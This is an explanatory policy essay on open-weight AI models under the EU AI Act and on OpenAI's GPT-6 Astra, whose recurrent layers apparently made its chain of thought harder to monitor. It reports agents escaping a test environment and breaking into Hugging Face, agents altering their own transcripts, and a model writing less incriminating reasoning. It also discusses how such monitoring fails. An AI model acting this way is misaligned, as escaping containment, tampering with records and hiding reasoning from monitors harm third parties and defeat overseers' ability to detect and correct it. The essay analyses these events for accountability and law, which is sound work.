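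Owners of a copy also depend on someone else for the next version. If Moonshot stops publishing weights, the copy will slowly become outdated. Seven of the ten models that handled the most text on the exchange OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight models built in China, so a change of policy there could leave many users without new ones. Fully open models let others continue the work, but somebody has to fund it. Ai2 received $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker NVIDIA, and a public consortium trained the Swiss model on public supercomputers.

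People can also depend on answers they can't check, and open weights don't directly change that. A doctor in the hospital with its own copy of Kimi is no better at spotting a wrong diagnosis than one who uses a closed service. Students who let an open model write their essays learn as little as those who use ChatGPT. Errors could also last longer in the hospital's own copy, because the supplier can't correct them until the hospital installs a new version.

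Open models may benefit users indirectly. If independent experts examine an open model and publish its faults, a doctor who can't check it herself can rely on them instead of on the company's word. This works only if someone has examined the version she uses, for the purpose she uses it for. Permission to inspect a model with 3 trillion weights doesn't guarantee that anyone with the money and skill will do it.

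### Open models under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act partly exempts open models. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation for the authorities. They must also give businesses that build on a model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

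Article 53 lifts both documentation duties if the company releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, its architecture and information on its use. The duties on copyright and training content remain because, as the Act's preamble explains, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data. The legislators thus distinguished open weights from full openness, and they were also stricter about licences than many companies are. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 deny the exemption to models whose licences allow only research or non-commercial use.

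The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company must then provide all the documentation, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attacks. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. The larger Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights, and its main dataset contains about 6 trillion tokens, so training it took roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, well below the threshold. An outsider can count the weights of an open-weight model but can't make this estimate unless the company states how many tokens it used.

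Openness doesn't excuse anyone who uses a model for high-risk decisions. A firm that builds a credit-scoring tool on Kimi will have the same duties as one that builds it on Claude, and a lender that uses either tool owes the applicant the same explanation under European law. But the lender using the Kimi tool may find it harder to provide one. The exemption for open models removes the developer's duty to inform businesses that build on the model, apparently on the assumption that an open release already gives them what they need. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba's scores in the Index suggest that it often won't. The law could keep the exemption for fully open models and require other developers to supply the missing documentation, which would cost a large company little.

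### The misuse objection

Opponents of open weights argue that some models are too dangerous to publish. A company that keeps its model closed can watch for people who try to use it for cyberattacks or weapons and ban them, and it can fix safeguards that fail. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, and anyone with a copy can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests and use it without the company seeing.

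Moonshot removed material on hacking from Kimi's training before it released the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Removing knowledge is a more robust precaution than teaching a model to refuse, since users can't extract knowledge the model never learned. But Kimi's predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the increase. The rest probably came from the model's improved general programming skills, which Moonshot couldn't remove without ruining the product. A skilled attacker could also train the released model on hacking material.

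Supporters of open release reply that a release should be judged by the harm it adds to what people could already do. Criminals misuse closed models too, and security teams can use open ones to find weaknesses before attackers do. Even if one model stays closed, open models may soon match its abilities. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months on long software tasks. If American companies stopped publishing weights, others could still do so, which may be one reason Washington decided against a ban it considered in the summer of 2026.

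This reply is stronger against a ban in one country than against caution by the company with the most capable open model, because that company's releases determine how far open models lag behind closed ones. Four months may also be long enough to fix many of the weaknesses that a new closed model can find. The case for delaying or withholding a release is therefore stronger for a model that far exceeds every other open model than for one that matches them.

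The objection is weak for the small models that researchers can retrain. A model like Olmicro is almost useless to a hacker, but a university can use it to study how training data produces a bias. For the most capable models, a company could keep the weights private and let independent auditors examine them on secure machines. The auditors could then repeat most of the experiments that outsiders have done on open models. However, customers would still lose access to a model if the company withdrew it.

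## GPT-6 Astra: reasoning partly outside words, and whether law should forbid it

An auditor who reads a model's chain of thought sees only what the model writes. Leading models have had to write a lot, because they can't solve a hard problem in one pass through their layers. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's next model used a technique that improved its performance but made it reveal less of its reasoning. Safety researchers feared that companies were about to give up one of their few ways to find out what a model is trying to do, and some called for regulation.

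### Running the same layers again

An ordinary language model passes its input through each of its layers once and then writes the next piece of text. With *recurrent depth*, the technique in the report, a model runs some of its layers several times before writing. For example, a hypothetical model with 80 layers that runs 20 of them four times goes through 60 + 4 × 20 = 140 steps for each piece of text instead of 80.

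The extra steps let the model do more without writing notes. Suppose it has to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 again, and each of the three divisions takes 45 steps (another invented number). In 80 steps it can finish only one division, so it must write down the result before continuing. In 140 steps it can do all three and write only "21", so a reader can no longer follow how it reached the answer.

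Some published models already work this way. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, who thought there was too much hype about Astra, pointed to Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs the same 22 layers twice. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer model without storing more weights. The design appeals to companies because a smaller, cheaper model can perform like a larger one.

A model that repeats its layers still has to do some of its reasoning in writing. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from September 2026, explains that such a model carries no more hidden information from one word to the next than an ordinary model does, and that at some point further repetitions probably stop helping. Researchers have also built experimental models that feed their internal numbers back into themselves in place of words. Those models could in principle reason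 for thousands of steps without writing anything a person could read. Critics call this "neuralese" and saw Astra as a step towards it.

### The alarm and OpenAI's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes him, along with an expletive from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of advanced AI. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry", according to *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the design "potentially reckless".

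The line that Adler mentioned was voluntary. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, had advised developers to prefer designs that need a chain of thought for long reasoning (*FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2026). The advice applied only "all else equal", and only until researchers could learn as much by looking inside a model.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He wrote that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023 that could do little in one step. He didn't deny that Astra used recurrence. The invented model above is also within a factor of two of its own 80-layer version, since 140 is 1.75 times 80. If Astra is no deeper than Pachocki said, it still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems.

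However, a factor of two may matter more than it sounds. The forum post cites research suggesting that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to handle tasks twice as long without a chain of thought, where length means the time a person would need. Doubling the layers would then double the task length about 2.6 times, making it about six times as long. This estimate is probably too high for Astra, because repeating old layers should help less than adding new ones. The post's author, who worked on the research, also doesn't trust the exact figure. Experts in the mathematics of computation told Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, that a limit on depth has to be very low to rule out much.

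Greenblatt raised a different objection, that Pachocki's statement would be true even if Astra had a "dial" for the number of repetitions that OpenAI had set low for now and could easily turn up. An ordinary model has no such dial because its depth is fixed before training. An experimental model called Huginn, which averaged 32 repetitions in training, could use 64 afterwards. But later models have mostly used fewer, according to an AI-written summary of the literature in the forum post. Loopie, the largest looped model that researchers had described by July 2026, uses two. Large numbers of repetitions may not be worth the extra computation.

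Several experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than about the example it set. If OpenAI can add some depth to improve performance, its competitors may add more. Kokotajlo would still be concerned even if OpenAI went no further.

### What OpenAI found when it tested Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, acknowledged that Astra was less *monitorable* than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it was harder for an observer to tell what the model was doing, for instance whether it was about to cause harm. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. Its chain of thought was therefore a less reliable record than Sol's, though OpenAI based this finding mainly on adversarial tests rather than ordinary use.

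OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But if the flags depended partly on reading the chain of thought, some of the drop could be due to Astra revealing less there, not behaving better. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways of checking a model that don't depend on its chain of thought.

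It is unclear how much the new design contributed to the decline. Pachocki wrote in September that monitorability was getting worse for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". He and his colleagues gave a more detailed account in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November. They found that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without a chain of thought, as do models with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI expects these effects to make more intelligent models harder to monitor.

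The November study supports Pachocki's claim that the problem doesn't depend on architecture, but it doesn't rule out that Astra's architecture contributed. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from Redwood Research, a safety organisation that works on controlling AI systems, calls the cause of Astra's decline unclear and says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. OpenAI could test this by training two otherwise similar models, one with repeated layers and one without, and comparing them. Outsiders can't run this test because they have neither the weights nor a description of the design.

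### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 showed why people outside OpenAI have an interest in what its models write. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious containment failures that summer.

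METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI finding out what the agents had done. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes their evidence as about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning, plus a message board. Computer logs can show which systems an agent entered, but its notes may reveal what it was looking for and whether it knew it had left the test. Hugging Face, the authorities and the public all had an interest in those answers, which depended on text that only OpenAI held.

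The transcripts weren't fully trustworthy. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7 percent of those it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out having missed better-hidden ones. The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page one for any sign that someone had examined the model's internal activity, and found none. The methods for doing so are still immature. Google DeepMind's specialists wrote in December 2025 that most of these methods struggle with large models that act over long periods in complicated settings.

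The incident still supports preserving readable reasoning. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring system, which reads chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The system wasn't running at the time. OpenAI is assessing its own product, but its estimate is plausible because the investigators later found so much in the same kind of text.

### Whether accountability needs readable reasoning

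Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter, who both work on law and AI, conclude from such incidents that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that companies must not make AI more capable at the expense of being able to examine it (*Suspicious Minds*, 18 November 2026). They describe the Hugging Face attack in criminal-law terms, as a "conspiracy" by highly persistent agents.

An agent's reasoning could matter to a court if, for example, a company's agent deleted files that the other side in a lawsuit had asked for. The logs would record the deletion, but they might look the same whether an employee told the agent to destroy evidence, the agent misunderstood an instruction to tidy up old files, or it decided by itself that its employer would be better off without them. A chain of thought could distinguish these cases. In the first, a court would punish the employee. In the second,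 the company should correct its instructions. In the third, nobody should use the model for such work until the developer has fixed it.

Lawyers who prefer to judge AI by its conduct would say that courts don't need to know what went on inside the agent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that today's AI programs don't have intentions as humans do. If liability depended on intention, people could escape it by using AI, and the programs are not the responsible parties anyway. A court could instead ask whether the company took reasonable care, or make it pay for the damage even if it did. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do.

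This is a good answer for compensation, because Hugging Face shouldn't have to prove what an agent was trying to do in order to recover its losses. But payment doesn't help anyone predict whether the same model will do it again. Investigators still look for the flight recorder after a plane crash, even though the airline has to compensate passengers. Payment also doesn't help a court decide whether the company had warning signs, which would matter under a standard of reasonable care.

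The argument also matters for LawAI's wider programme. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes a proposal to require, in certain settings, AI agents that are designed to refuse illegal orders and the use of illegal means. Someone would have to check that an agent refuses for the right reason. An agent that obeys the law only when it suspects a test could produce the same record of refusals as one that always obeys it, so testing can't replace explanation here as easily as it can for a medical program that doesn't recognise tests.

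However, a chain of thought may not be a full or honest account of a model's reasoning. Models often leave out what influenced them, as the hint experiments found, and some of the Hugging Face agents edited their transcripts. Innocent reasoning in a transcript would therefore prove little, although an incriminating sentence would still be strong evidence. Courts treat people's emails in a similar way, but they can also question the person who wrote them.

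### Whether the text is too fragile for law

Another objection is that readable reasoning may not last long enough to build law on. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, warned of this more than a year before Astra. It calls monitoring written reasoning imperfect but promising, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Greenblatt and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both co-wrote the paper. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had therefore helped ask developers to report the kind of change now in dispute.

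*Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains that a model's written reasoning is informative because training typically rewards the final answer and doesn't directly judge the reasoning. OpenAI found that penalising bad thoughts can teach a model to hide them.

The law could therefore make chains of thought less useful as evidence. If courts regularly held companies liable because of incriminating sentences in them, a company could reduce its legal risk by making its model behave better, but also by training it to write less or to sound more innocent. Lawmakers could forbid companies from training models to make the text look good, and require them to report any training that affects it. Companies would still have some incentive to make the text look good, since plaintiffs would still quote it in court.

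Some OpenAI employees replied to critics that monitoring the chain of thought was never a perfect or permanent solution, and that researchers should work on reading a model's internal activity directly. *What is neuralese?*, an essay written the day after the first report, compares this to choosing someone for a high-stakes job by scanning their brain instead of interviewing them. Interviews are unreliable, but nobody would give them up before the scans worked, and even then using both would be sensible. The comparison is fair for now, because internal methods could contribute little to the Hugging Face investigation. It supports laws that protect the ability to examine a model by whatever means work best, not only by reading its text.

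### What current laws ask of frontier developers

Three American states have passed laws for companies that build the most advanced models. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) reports that California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 all require these companies to report certain safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, whose models take large amounts of computing power to train, must also publish a framework setting out their safety standards. Illinois requires a yearly independent audit as well.

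None of these laws requires a model to reason in readable text. Under California's law, an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer is more likely to discover such deception if it can read the model's chain of thought, but the law still allows developers to build models without one. LaRoche mainly criticizes the laws for requiring a report without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. A company could report an incident on time even if its agents' transcripts no longer existed.

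The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation that covers a model's architecture, so regulators could learn that a model repeats its layers even if the public doesn't. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the act, asks developers of the most capable models to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. Companies that sign the code must assess and reduce serious risks. The code gives transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of a safeguard, but companies can use others instead.

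The broadest bill in Congress would instead ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to release such systems. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission* that they would also have to give the department complete access to their data centres and digital systems.

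Neither report mentions a rule on readable reasoning, but the department could presumably require readable reasoning as a condition of approval. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats will now take control, but it is uncertain whether the party's moderates will support the bill, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

### A ban, a duty to disclose and a duty to keep records

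Lawmakers could address the problem directly by forbidding some designs, making companies reveal how readable their models are, or making them keep evidence for investigators.

| Rule | What it would have meant for Astra | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban | OpenAI could not have used repeated layers, or only up to a limit | Training can make the text less informative without any forbidden design |
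| Duty to disclose | OpenAI would have published Astra's depth and standard test results | People may learn of a danger without being able to stop it |
| Duty to keep records | After an incident, investigators would have the transcripts and a working copy of the model | The records are worth less if the model writes down less |

A ban on reasoning outside words would have to define what it forbids, and *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* distinguishes two ways to do this. A categorical rule would forbid a model to feed its reasoning back to itself in any form except natural language. A threshold rule would allow other forms up to a certain number of steps. The categorical rule is harder to weaken gradually. The essay on neuralese reports a worry among safety researchers that companies will make a series of decisions, each reasonable in itself, until no safeguard is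 left, and a threshold makes that easier. But a categorical rule can also forbid harmless designs, such as a model that runs its 60 layers twice and so has about the same depth as an ordinary model with 120.

Redwood Research has proposed a measure that a threshold rule could use. It counts the longest series of elementary calculations that a model can perform without passing through readable text. For an ordinary model this is roughly

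layers × (4 × log₂ *w* + log₂ *t* + 17),

where *w* is how many internal numbers the model uses for each piece of text and *t* is the length of the text in pieces, with both logarithms rounded up. If the invented model has a *w* of 8,192 and a *t* of 131,072, each layer counts for 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 calculations.

| Invented model | Longest unwritten series |
| --- | --- |
| 80 layers, each run once | 80 × 86 = 6,880 |
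| The same, with 20 layers run four times | 140 × 86 = 12,040 |
| 80 layers, feeding internal numbers back 1,000 times instead of writing | 1,000 × 6,880 = 6,880,000 |

Redwood found no open-weight model with a chain of thought that exceeded 17,000. A legal limit somewhat above that would allow the first two models and clearly exclude the third. A regulator could also apply it before training starts, unlike a test of the finished model.

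The measure has flaws that matter more in a statute than in research. It counts a chain of thought as readable if the model first learned to write from human text, even if later training has made the chain illegible. It also gives the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth that Redwood itself considers misleading. If the formula were written into law, a company could design its models around it.

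On current evidence, a ban on models like Astra would be hard to justify. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its repeated layers caused the decline in readability, and OpenAI's study suggests the decline would continue without them. The case for banning models that reason at length in internal numbers is stronger, because their unwritten reasoning could be hundreds of times longer and few customers would lose anything today. But an American ban wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. Redwood already considers a design change in the Chinese model Kimi K3 somewhat concerning for the same reason.

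Disclosure would at least show whether a ban is needed. Anyone can calculate the depth of Kimi K3, because its design is public. For Astra, the public has only Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4, whose depth OpenAI never published. When Hashim asked the company for more detail, it referred him to Pachocki's post. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to share evidence on how their designs and training methods affect monitoring. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions, each with one feasible indicator that companies would report regularly. A company could give commercially sensitive details to a regulator and publish only the results.

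Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that such indicators would have to come before audits because AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, which leaves an auditor little to check. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that disclosure works well for a tool like COMPAS, which is simple but secret, and less well for a system that can recognise a test and change its behaviour. Such a system could make a published readability score wrong, but not a figure for depth, which depends only on the design.

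Voluntary disclosure also depends on employees who feel free to talk to outsiders. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had worked on the cause of Astra's decline in monitorability. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking the story to The Information and write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. Whoever is right, a legal duty to publish specific figures would make disclosure depend less on whether individual employees have the courage to speak.

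A duty to keep records would be the easiest of the three to justify now, because it would have helped in July regardless of the agents' architecture. It would also fill the gap that LaRoche found in the state laws. A company would have to store its agents' transcripts where the agents can't alter them, and keep a usable copy of any model involved in a serious incident. Investigators could then question the model and, as methods improve, examine its internal activity. Transcripts can contain users' private conversations, so the law would need to limit how long companies keep them and who may read them. Lawmakers could begin with agents that companies run internally, like OpenAI's in July, because their transcripts would contain few customers' secrets.

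But a duty to keep a model's written reasoning could encourage companies to build models that write less of it down, since courts would then have less to read. Lawmakers who impose this duty would therefore also need to require companies to disclose how much their models can do without written reasoning.
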